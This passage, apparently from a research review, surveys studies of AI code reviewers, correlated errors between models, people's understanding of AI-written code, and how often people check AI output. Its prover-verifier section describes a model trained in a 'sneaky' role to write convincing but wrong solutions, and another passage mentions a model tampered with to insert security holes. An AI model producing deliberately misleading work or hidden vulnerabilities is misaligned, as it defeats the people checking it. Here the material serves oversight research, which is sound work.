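Companies often measure AI reviewers by how many of their comments developers act on. At the appliance maker Beko, developers marked 73.8% of automated comments as resolved, according to *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024). Most survey respondents reported a minor improvement in code quality. Yang and colleagues note that developers in the same study also reported faulty and irrelevant comments, and that changes took longer on average to close.

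*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that a developer can resolve a review comment, by applying a suggested edit or closing the discussion, without fixing the problem. It also mentions a Google figure of 7.5%, which is the share of all reviewers' comments that programmers addressed by applying an edit suggested by a machine-learning system. That figure doesn't show how many problems were fixed.

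The share of AI review comments followed by a code change also varies widely between tools. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) examined 22,326 AI comments in 178 open-source projects. For one tool, 97% of comments were followed by no change to the file, compared with 49% for another. When a file did change, the developer may have had a reason other than the comment.

Having people judge the comments gives better evidence about precision. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) had ChatGPT review 179 changes that people had already reviewed. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the points the human reviewers had made. It also raised many others, and the researchers considered about 40% of those meaningful. So ChatGPT could add to a human review, but someone would have to discard more than half of its additional points.

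### Whether people catch more with an AI reviewer

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) with 29 developers who had an average of 11 years' programming experience. The developers carried out 72 reviews of small programs containing planted problems, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors. They worked without help, with a review by ChatGPT, or with a supposedly automated review that listed every planted problem.

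ChatGPT's reviews increased the number of minor problems developers found, but not the number of serious ones. Developers kept 89% of the problems ChatGPT reported. They also concentrated on the lines it had pointed to, whereas people working alone commented on many different parts of the code. If this also happens with newer systems, the 82.1% estimate is too high, because people would miss some bugs they would have found on their own.

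Neither kind of AI review saved developers time, not even the one that listed every planted problem. Developers still had to interpret each comment and check it against the code, and they were no more confident in their reviews.

McAleese and colleagues reported a more favourable result, perhaps because they used a specially trained critic and shorter programs. Both experiments used models from the GPT-4 generation. Opus 5 may find serious bugs that those models missed, but its benchmark score doesn't measure how many of its correct comments people would accept or how many faults they would stop looking for themselves.

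### Why the same model may repeat the mistake

A critic is most useful when it doesn't make the same mistakes as the model whose output it checks. If one model does both jobs, it may misread the request the same way twice, just as it can when it writes tests for its own code.

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 programs wrong, and a critic misses 20% of faulty programs regardless of what is wrong with them, so 20 go undetected. Now suppose that half of the faulty programs result from misunderstandings that the critic shares. It misses all 50 of these and 10 of the other 50, so 60 go undetected. A test of the critic on unrelated bugs would still show a detection rate of 80%.

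de Alfaro, Aubert and colleagues (2026), in *Plainbook*, designed a data-analysis tool that lets users choose a different critic. The user describes each step of an analysis in ordinary language, and an AI system writes the code, which stays hidden unless the user asks to see it. A "Validate code" button sends the description, the code and its context to a model, which answers yes or no and explains any mismatch. In one example, the user wants to know in how many years each country has played football, and the model reports that the code counts some years twice. The user can then have the code rewritten with this diagnosis in mind.

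Plainbook works with Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies, so one can check the other's code. De Alfaro and colleagues expect a model to approve its own code in most cases. They also worry that someone could have tampered with a model to make it insert security holes, which another provider's model might notice. Someone who receives a Plainbook file from a colleague can have a model of their choice check the whole file before they run it.

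The Plainbook researchers have not measured how much it helps to use a second provider's model as the checker. The checker also compares the code only with the user's description, so if the user forgets to say how to resolve ties, both models may accept code that returns whichever sequence appears first. Plainbook therefore also lets users run a step on a small, simplified table and check the result by eye. The researchers used Plainbook for a university committee's analyses and found that people with little coding experience could use it, but they did not run a controlled experiment.

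### How independent different models are

Models from different companies are only partly independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Agreement was higher for models from the same developer, models with the same basic architecture, and more accurate models. The strongest available critic may therefore share more errors with a strong writer than a weaker critic would.

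*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters make errors of equal typical size with correlation $\rho$, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error to

$$\frac{1+2\rho}{3}$$

of what it is for one forecaster. With independent errors this is 33%, but with a correlation of 0.77 it is 85%, so the second and third models add little. Forecasting differs from checking code, however, since a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

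How often two models make the same mistake can depend heavily on which models are paired. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) looked at difficult science questions that at least one of two models got wrong, and calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer. The share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four example pairs.

In the one direct comparison on code review, combining reviews from different models did not work better than combining reviews from the same model. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol combine three independent reviews of each change. It caught about 60.8% of the bugs when all three reviews came from GPT-5.6 Sol, and 59.8% when they came from different models, including one from another company. A single review caught 57.3%. The code was mostly written by people, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model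 is especially likely to miss faults in its own code.

### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Developers can also train the writing model to produce work that is easier to check. They have to choose the reward carefully, because training a model on human approval can lead people to accept more of its work without making that work more correct.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model to solve grade-school mathematics problems, at first rewarding only correct final answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

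The researchers then used a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for convincing but wrong ones.

The verifier's training data for the next round includes the sneaky solutions. The verifier gets harder to fool, and the helpful prover learns to write solutions that the verifier can tell apart from convincing wrong ones. Although the training involved no human judges, by the end people judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the original model's, and the prover solved many more problems than the original model did.

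But the prover solved about 60% of the problems, while the model trained only for correct answers solved about 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". The method also needs problems with known answers, which are hard to find for most of the tasks people give AI systems.

Verifiers trained with roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power became harder to fool, but one as large as the prover did not. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

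In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoid the legibility tax by splitting the prover's job between two models. A solver learns only to find correct answers, and a translator rewrites each solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, while a model trained on the ordinary prover-verifier game was right only 22.3% of the time. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this model may have done badly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people find the translations easier to check.

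### Reading with a list of faults

Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explanation. A legible solution lets readers check whether it is correct, but it doesn't have to show how the model reached its answer. Kim and Lee's translator may present a different argument from the solver's, which is harmless if readers only want to check the answer but could mislead them if they want to understand the solver.

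Critics are even less focused on comprehension. Tufano and colleagues suggest that AI reviews didn't make developers more confident because the reviews point out possible problems without helping developers understand the program. Still, a specific criticism can show a person what to read. If a critic reports that the two-letter function breaks ties wrongly and quotes its last line, the user knows which line to read and may learn how the function works.

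People may also read the critic's list of faults instead of the code. A user who sees "no problems found" may never open the code, and Plainbook is partly designed for this, since its users often can't read code. Skipping the code saves time, but the user learns only that a model found no mismatch with the description. Even people who read the code may skip the parts that the critic didn't mention. If several colleagues start from the same AI review, they may all skip the same parts, and the team loses some of the benefit of having several reviewers.

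## What people understand of code an AI wrote for them

Writing a program by hand requires deciding what each line should do, and the programmer usually understands the program by the end. People who request a program from an AI system can skip those decisions. In most of the recent experiments that tested their understanding, they understood the code less well than people who wrote more of it themselves.

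### Own code, generated code and unseen code

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java tasks: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. Each participant solved one task alone and one with a chat model, Qwen3-32B, and only read the description of the third. No participant knew beforehand that their comprehension would be tested.

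Both solutions had to pass the researchers' tests. The researchers then inserted four faults into each, for example by changing a plus to a minus or reversing a condition, and put five into a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants searched all three programs for the faults without any other tools.

| | Written alone | Written with the model | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
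| Mean length of the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Modelled time per fault found (seconds) | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Found faults that people said they remembered | 59.3% | 34.3% | not reported |

People took an estimated 2.7 times as long with unseen code as with their own, based on a statistical model that adjusts for differences between tasks and between people. One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison.

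The difference between generated and unseen code is large and well supported. Prompting the model, judging its answers and fitting them together evidently taught people something about the code. The difference between generated and self-written code is smaller and only just significant (*p* = .043), with a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 38% less time per fault for self-written code.

Participants needed 14 minutes 31 seconds on average to write a solution with the model and 24 minutes 41 seconds without it. Screen recordings show no obvious difference in how they checked the two solutions, even though the model saved them about ten minutes. For instance, 26 people ran the program's main method when working alone and 25 when working with the model. Ten participants admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially, including one who said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's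 a problem for my future self."

### What the search for faults measures

Participants could find some faults from memory, without understanding the calculation. The researchers altered code that participants had seen in its correct form minutes earlier, so anyone who remembered a plus sign would notice that it was now a minus sign.

Memory doesn't help in this way with a model's own mistakes, because they are in the code from the start. Someone who watched a model write the two-letter function from the earlier sections might remember its last line perfectly and still miss the mistake in it, because nobody has changed the line. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people know their own code better, but weaker evidence that they would catch more of a model's errors. Oertel and colleagues accept that they may have measured recall as well as comprehension. They point out that people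 who rated their understanding of a solution one point higher on a five-point scale also took about 20% less time per fault.

The tasks were also only one method long, and the search took place soon after the code was written. Three participants saw little or no difference in their understanding of such small programs but expected a difference with larger ones. The advantage of self-written code could shrink after a few months, when the author has forgotten most of it.

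The choice of model also matters. In the researchers' trials, Qwen3-32B never solved the grade task on its first attempt from the description alone, so participants had to engage with its code to get it working. A stronger model might leave them less to do and less reason to read the code, but it might also write code that is closer to what they expected and so easier to follow.

### Learning an unfamiliar library

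A developer can also use AI to avoid learning something that would help with later programs. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that saw their code and could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

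In the first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

In the main study, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than the group without AI (*p* = .01), a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, reports a slightly larger gap, with averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

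The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The median participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned by resolving errors themselves, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't control how many errors people encountered.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked. The last row of the table combines two of their groups, one that asked for explanations along with the code and one that asked afterwards.

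| How people used the assistant | People | Mean time (minutes) | Mean quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write code and also asked for explanations | 5 | 24 | 68% and 86% |

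People who had the assistant write code and then asked about it scored at least as well as people who worked without AI. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference. However, participants chose their own way of working, and the groups were tiny. People who ask follow-up questions may be more curious or more capable to begin with, so the table isn't evidence that someone else would score 30 points higher by doing the same.

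### A coding agent and a chatbot

Chat assistants leave a fair amount of work to the user, whereas a coding agent edits the files itself. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with a deliberately limited chatbot, both based on GPT-4.1. Fifty-four computer science students built a variation of tic-tac-toe as a web page. The chatbot could not see their files and offered only short, generic snippets, so its users had to write or adapt the code themselves.

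The students who used the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own code while seeing only the snippets included in the questions.

| Question | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names occur in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
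| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

Agent users scored close to chance when asked to pick out their own code from two snippets. This is mostly a test of memory, and people tend to recognise code they typed themselves. Their difficulty identifying a snippet's purpose is more serious, because a student who can see the code and still can't tell what it is for hasn't understood it. But agent users predicted the effects of a change as well as chatbot users did. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still understand how the website behaves.

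The students then had 20 minutes to add coloured symbols, a reset button and a new way of winning, with only the chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well. In a statistical model of the results, the agent's users gained about 18 percentage points from starting with better code but lost about 20 from understanding it less.

Students who knew more about web programming understood their code better, whether they used the chatbot or the agent. They also built better websites with the chatbot, but students of all levels built good websites with the agent, so a teacher or employer who saw only the finished website would have learned little about whether the student understood the code.

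### Existing code, small samples and beginners

In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added two features to an existing sports application of 3,818 lines, one without GitHub Copilot and one with it. With Copilot, they finished the first part in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it. Their scores on questions about the application were almost the same, at 7.86 of 15 points without Copilot and 7.27 with it (*p* = .59).

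All 15 participants worked without Copilot first, so they already knew the application when they started using Copilot. This should have raised their second score and may have hidden a loss of understanding. Fifteen people are also too few to distinguish a modest loss from none.

Oertel and colleagues describe another small study, *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI among 21 participants. But developers who let the AI steer their work did well only while they had it, and struggled with comprehension and with applying what they had learned to new tasks.

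In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether beginners can follow AI-written code. They gave 32 students from introductory programming courses five tasks each. In each task, the student read a description of a function and predicted what it should return for three inputs, then read code from the model Code Llama and predicted what that code would return for the same inputs.

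One function was supposed to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list, so "cab" and "tea" should become "aet" and "bac". A faulty version reversed the words again after sorting and returned "tea" and "cab". To predict both the correct output and the faulty version's output, a student has to understand the request and the code separately and notice that they differ.

Students succeeded on 32.5% of the tasks. The obstacles included unfamiliar Python syntax, difficulty with English among non-native speakers, and automation bias, the tendency to trust what a machine produces. The study had no human-written code for comparison, so it doesn't show that AI-written code is harder to read. The researchers also deliberately included faulty and complex functions.

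| Study | People | What they had to do | Result with AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | 35 | Find inserted faults | 80% | 88.5% in self-written code |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | Answer a quiz on a new library | 50% | 67% without AI |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 | Answer questions about their own code | about 67% (calculated) | about 84% with the chatbot |
| Qiao and colleagues | 15 | Answer questions about an existing application | 48% | 52% without AI |
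| Alakmeh and colleagues | 21 | Comprehension tasks | No major difference | No AI |
| Zi and colleagues | 32 | Predict results from AI-written code | 32.5% of tasks | None |

The percentages measure different things, so comparisons are mainly useful within a row. The three larger comparisons all showed a loss of understanding. In each, participants were tested on something that those without the AI's code had worked out for themselves (the solution, the library or the website). Qiao and colleagues asked about an application that no participant had written, and the evidence for a loss is weak. Five of the six studies used students or small samples of developers on tasks of about an hour or less, and only Balepur and colleagues tested an agent that edits files by itself.

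### Does understanding help people catch errors?

Much of the concern about these losses is that people who understand code less will miss more of its errors. The studies provide some evidence for this, but it is mostly correlational. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, students who understood their website better also extended it more successfully, but both may reflect general ability, which a 12-question background quiz can only partly measure.

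Qiao and colleagues split the participants at the median comprehension score and counted how often each person looked over the code straight after writing or inserting some. The higher-scoring group did this 10.8 times on average and the lower-scoring group 2.3 times. Inspecting the code may have improved participants' understanding, but people who already understood more may also have found it more worthwhile to look. With only eight people in one group and seven in the other, a few unusual participants could account for much of the gap.

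Two studies, by Oertel and colleagues and by Shen and Tamkin, come closer to showing an effect because they randomly assigned people to work with or without the model. Writing code by hand improved people's ability to find or diagnose faults afterwards, but it changed several things at once. In the first study, people who worked without the model spent ten minutes longer on the task and remembered more of the code. In the second, they ran into more errors. Understanding may be the whole reason for the improvement or only part of it.

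An experiment could isolate the effect of understanding by giving everyone the same generated programs and requirements, then teaching half of them how the programs work. The other half would spend equal time on something else, such as rereading the requirements. Some programs would contain mistakes that a model had made, and the researchers would record how many wrong programs and how many correct ones each group rejected. If the taught group rejected more wrong programs without rejecting more correct ones, the improvement would be due to understanding.

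The answer probably depends on the fault. A wrong total on an invoice is obvious to anyone who knows the right total, but the tie fault in the two-letter function is easier to find for someone who understands the code.

People seem to have some sense of how well they understand their code. In the studies by Oertel and by Balepur, their self-ratings tracked their test results. This could help them decide when to check more thoroughly, but 18 of 33 participants in Oertel's study gave their own solution and the generated one the same rating. People who know roughly how well they understand a program may also still not know whether a particular judgement about it is right. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, people were equally confident about assertions they had judged rightly and wrongly.

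### Cognitive debt

In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared releasing immature code to taking on a debt. Releasing the code early saves time at first, but later changes take longer until someone improves it. Several researchers now use a similar metaphor, "cognitive debt" or "comprehension debt", for code that works but that its owners don't understand.

The term "cognitive debt" does not yet have a settled meaning. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026), as Oertel and colleagues summarise it, uses the term for a team's loss of shared understanding of its software. Other researchers use it for a decline in a person's own skills or mental effort. Oertel and colleagues define it for their experiment as insufficient understanding for a specific task. By that definition, a person can have cognitive debt for code they wrote years ago and have forgotten, but not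 necessarily for a generated program they will never need to change.

In all these versions, the metaphor means that someone will later have to correct, extend or explain the code, and will then need the understanding they skipped. Making up for that might even take more time than they saved.

The experiments support the first half of this claim, that people who use AI often understand less of the resulting code. There is much less evidence that this causes problems later. Oertel's participants saved about ten minutes by using the model and spent only 30 seconds longer searching for faults, so they still saved time overall. But they missed one fault in five, compared with about one in nine in their own code, and a missed fault can cause far more than ten minutes of extra work. In Balepur's study, people who had used an agent were no slower or worse overall when they had to extend their websites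 without it.

Neither study could measure a debt that builds up over months, as a project grows and its original developers leave. Supporters of the metaphor can fairly say that these are the conditions they worry about. But the size of the debt is a guess until someone measures it under those conditions.

### Components that nobody reads

There is a serious argument that generated code needs good tests and a clear specification, but that a person doesn't have to read it. Programmers have always relied on code they don't understand. Most people who call Python's `max` have never read its source code, and few could explain how a compiler or a database works inside. They trust these components because they are well tested, and modern software would be impossible if programmers had to understand all the code they used.

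Eleven of Oertel's participants said they were more comfortable leaving the model tasks that were less critical, less complex or easy to verify. Balepur and colleagues likewise accept that someone who builds a personal website for fun may not need to understand its code.

But a programmer who uses `max` still needs to know what it does, including what it returns in a tie. The argument shows that people don't need to know how a component works inside, but the fault in the two-letter function came from a mismatch between what `max` does and what the request required. `max` also has documentation, maintainers who understand it, and millions of users who would have noticed a wrong result, while a function that a model has just written has one user and perhaps a generated comment.

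If AI systems can maintain code as well as write it, explaining or replacing a function in seconds, the code's owner may never need to understand it. This is a reasonable prediction for small functions with good tests. It's riskier for whole applications, because a later request can break a rule that no test covers, as when the systems studied by Vir and colleagues dropped the rule about finished tasks.

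A trial lasting six months or a year could show which of the two views is right. Some teams would have to explain each piece of generated code before adding it to their project, while others would spend the same amount of time writing tests. Both groups would keep using AI tools. Researchers would then compare how long changes took and how many faults reached users, especially faults that the tests did not cover. The first group should do better as the projects grow if the debt is real, but the second should do at least as well if generated code can be treated like any other component.

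Balepur's extension task was a small version of such a trial, but it lasted 20 minutes and participants had to work without the agent. Its results are more relevant to developers who will sometimes have to work without AI, for example during an outage or on confidential code, than to those who always have an agent available.

### Practices that prompt understanding

Some people try to keep the speed of AI assistance without losing track of the code. In Oertel's interviews, seven participants said they ask for smaller pieces of code, six said they spend extra time studying the result, and six said they use a language model to help them understand code. Another seven said they avoid AI for hobby projects or when they want to learn something. The experiment did not test whether these habits work.

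Some indirect evidence suggests that people understand code better in smaller pieces. Among Balepur's agent users, those with shorter JavaScript files understood their code better. The seven who accepted the agent's changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through by sending another prompt. But the first group also knew more about web programming beforehand. Balepur and colleagues suggest that when a user pastes in a task description, the agent could encourage them to review the code and rewrite the request in technical terms, though they have not tried this.

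There is better evidence that the form of an explanation matters. In the Ivie experiment described earlier, programmers learned more from short labels beside the code than from a chatbot. Each programmer used both tools, so differences in curiosity or ability can't easily explain the result. Shen and Tamkin mention learning modes in ChatGPT and Claude Code as possible aids, but their study used an ordinary assistant.

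Expecting a test may also help. Oertel and colleagues cite experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 people, in which participants who could hand part of a task to an external aid later remembered less. The loss almost disappeared when the researchers required people to use the aid but told them about the memory test in advance. Those experiments did not involve programming, but Oertel and Balepur both did not tell participants about their comprehension tests in advance, so their results may overstate the loss for developers who know they will have to maintain the code.

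A coding tool could create that expectation by quizzing users on the code they have just accepted. Balepur and colleagues have already built most of what this would require. They had a language model write questions about each student's own website and found few errors in the questions. They used the quiz to measure understanding, so another experiment would be needed to test whether regular quizzes improve it.

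The two predictions in Zi's study would make a particularly useful quiz, because they test a user's understanding of the requirement separately from their understanding of the code. For the two-letter function, the user would first say what "gatc" should give and then what the code will return for it. A user who answers "at" and then "ga" has understood the function and found its fault. If they answer "at" both times, they have misread the code, and running it in the sandbox would show this in a second by returning "ga".

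## How much people check and when checking pays

Aids help only if people use them, but most of the experiments described so far gave participants little to do except check, so they show little about how much people check without being asked. Surveys and records of real work are better evidence, although surveys rely on self-reports and most of the records come from software teams.

### What the public reports

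Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. The sample matched the census on age, gender, race, region and income. In one open question, they asked whether people check generative AI output and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers, 669 (75%) said they check at least sometimes. That includes 13% who said they always check and 28% who just said yes. Another 24% said they check rarely or never.

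The 75% is a share of those who answered the question, and 669 people are only 45% of the whole sample. The question received 951 answers, and 950 people reported using generative AI, so the figure probably describes users rather than the general public.

A quarter of the answers mentioned comparing the output with other sources, usually through a search engine or a website. Some people follow the links in the AI's output, put the same question to a second AI tool, or ask someone who knows the subject. Others read the output for relevance, grammar or tone, which would not reveal a wrong fact.

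About 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this approach fails when errors are hard to spot.

Some people who don't check said they use AI only for entertainment or other unimportant things, and some said they have found it reliable. Others said checking would defeat the purpose of using AI: "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

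The 75% figure may overstate how much people check. The question came after two others about AI mistakes, which could have prompted people to present themselves as careful, and "checking" can mean anything from a glance to an hour's research. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, participants who were given links opened one only about a quarter of the time, though they were different people doing a different task.

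### What developers report

The best-known figures on developers come from a 2026 survey of more than 1,100 professionals by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code. In the survey, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to be correct, but only 48% said they always check it before committing it (recording it in the project's history). Sonar calls this difference a "verification gap", a term that LeadDev's *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) repeats.

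Sonar profits if companies worry about this gap, and its summary of the survey advertises better results among users of its product. The comparison is also lopsided. A developer who thinks AI code is right 99% of the time and checks nine changes out of ten may be careful, but would still count as not fully trusting the code and not always checking it.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an independent survey of 203 developers who work with coding agents, asked how they review the agents' code. Of these developers, 63% compare it with the requirements, 56% inspect the diffs (line-by-line lists of what changed) and 53% try to understand the approach behind the changes. Half require an additional human review for high-risk changes. These figures can't be used to check Sonar's 48%, because they cover which methods people use, not how often they use them. The survey does support Sonar's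 broader claim that checking is a strain, since 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents and only 2% generally found reviewing agents' code unchallenging.

Surveys of how much people check AI output are hard to compare because they ask about different things. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026), which builds on a survey of 163 software professionals in Finland, notes that different studies ask whether people "verify", "double-check", "assess" or "inspect" code. A developer might honestly say yes to one and no to another. Questions about trust measure checking even less directly, because people can lose trust without checking more. According to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), the share of developers who trust AI's accuracy fell from 40% in earlier years to 29%. Anyone can take part in Stack Overflow's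 survey, so its respondents are not a random sample of developers (Our World in Data, 2026).

### Watching analysts check

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 people at a large software company judge analyses by ChatGPT's Code Interpreter, a tool that writes and runs code. Participants thought aloud as they worked in an interface that showed the AI's explanation and code beside the original table, the intermediate tables and the result.

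One task was to find how many items bought in November had been returned. The AI answered five, the number of units, but the correct answer was two because the analysis was supposed to count distinct products. In another task, the AI listed the top-rated Nivea products but left out everything under the brand name "Nivea Men".

The researchers recorded 52 checks from start to finish. In 41 of them, the analyst began with the procedure, reading the explanation or the code to find out what the AI had done. Analysts noticed a possible problem and kept investigating on 31 occasions, and on 17 of these they turned to the data, for example by filtering the original table for Nivea products.

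Checking the procedure and checking the data support each other. Reading the procedure gives the analyst a specific problem to look for, and the data can show whether it is there. Some analysts used quick tests that need little code, such as checking whether a set of percentages adds up to 100. One analyst who knew no Python worked out how he would do the analysis in SQL, a language for querying databases, and compared his steps with the AI's.

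But the two checks are not independent when the analyst takes the expected result from the AI. In the November task, one participant formed a wrong expectation from the AI's explanation and code, then accepted the answer because the result table matched that expectation.

Gu and colleagues told participants that the analyses might contain mistakes, and the practice task contained one. The study therefore shows how analysts check when checking is their assigned task, but not how often they would check with a deadline and an answer that looks fine.

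### Review when the volume of code grows

Software teams leave better records because many review each other's changes on a platform that stores every comment and approval. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses such records from a mid-sized software company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted changes per engineer within a year.

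By the tenth month, the company was labelling about 90% of proposed changes as AI-written. The total number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer had roughly doubled.

| Share of proposed changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
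| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three changes a month throughout. If the shares and the volumes have the same starting point, the number of changes that received a written comment rose to about 3.1 × 21/39 ≈ 1.7 times the earlier level. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. People did roughly as much careful reviewing as before, and most of the additional code was either approved without comment or reviewed by AI.

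The records don't show that quality suffered. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out a slower one, because these measures miss many defects and all maintenance problems. The skipped human reviews might have caught few serious faults, the AI reviewers may have replaced them well, or the faults may not have surfaced yet. The records also come from a single company that was unusually keen on AI.

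*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with traceable AI use, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who direct many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. Their changes were already reviewed less often in early 2024, at about 50%, before such agents were in use.

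In both sets of records, the amount of code a person submits seems to matter more than whether AI wrote it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-labelled changes were as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month.

Reviewers' accounts fit these records. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most respondents said they had more changes to review, and 26% called low-effort AI-generated submissions from newcomers a major problem. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said the load can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI reviewers did not report less difficulty keeping up, though the teams with the most trouble may be the most likely to adopt such tools.

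Christian Kästner, a professor of software engineering, told LeadDev about an assignment in which students had to repair a security hole in an AI agent. A coding assistant proposed an impressive-sounding fix that didn't work, and about 80% of the students lost points because they believed it. This is a teacher's anecdote, and it's unclear how many students tested the fix.

### A rule for when to check

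Nobody should check everything. A wrong recipe suggestion costs little, and a person who verified each one would be better off with a cookbook. A check is worth making when

$$p \times d \times L > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the output is wrong, $d$ is the chance that the check finds the fault if there is one, $L$ is the loss avoided by finding it now, and $c$ is the cost of the check. The left side is the average loss that the check prevents.

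Suppose one generated program in ten is wrong ($p = 0.1$) and an undetected fault causes 200 minutes of extra work later. Running the program on an example takes 2 minutes and finds 30% of faults. Reading it carefully takes 15 minutes and finds 50%. These numbers are invented. The table gives the average gain per program in minutes.

| Check | If a fault costs 200 minutes | If a fault costs 1,000 minutes |
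|---|---|---|
| Run ($d = 0.3$, $c = 2$) | 6 − 2 = 4 | 30 − 2 = 28 |
| Careful reading ($d = 0.5$, $c = 15$) | 10 − 15 = −5 | 50 − 15 = 35 |

With the smaller loss, only the run saves time overall, even though the reading finds more faults. With the larger loss, both save time, and the reading saves more. The reading breaks even at a loss of 300 minutes and the run at about 67.

The reasons people gave Kelley and colleagues match the terms of the rule fairly well. People who use AI for entertainment have a small $L$, those who have found it reliable believe $p$ is small, and those in a hurry have a large $c$. Developers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) likewise review code for customers more strictly than code for internal use or experiments. By this rule, a developer who doesn't "always" check may be behaving sensibly, so Sonar's 48% isn't alarming in itself, though it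 would be if the code that goes unchecked included payment systems.

People can misjudge every term, but they experience only $c$ each time. They learn about $p$ and $d$ only when a fault comes to light, which may take months if the fault slips through. Someone who has accepted fifty answers without noticing a problem may conclude that the system is reliable, even though some of the answers were wrong. The experiments described earlier also suggest that people overestimate $d$. Programmers who caught only half of the incorrect assertions were still confident in their judgements.

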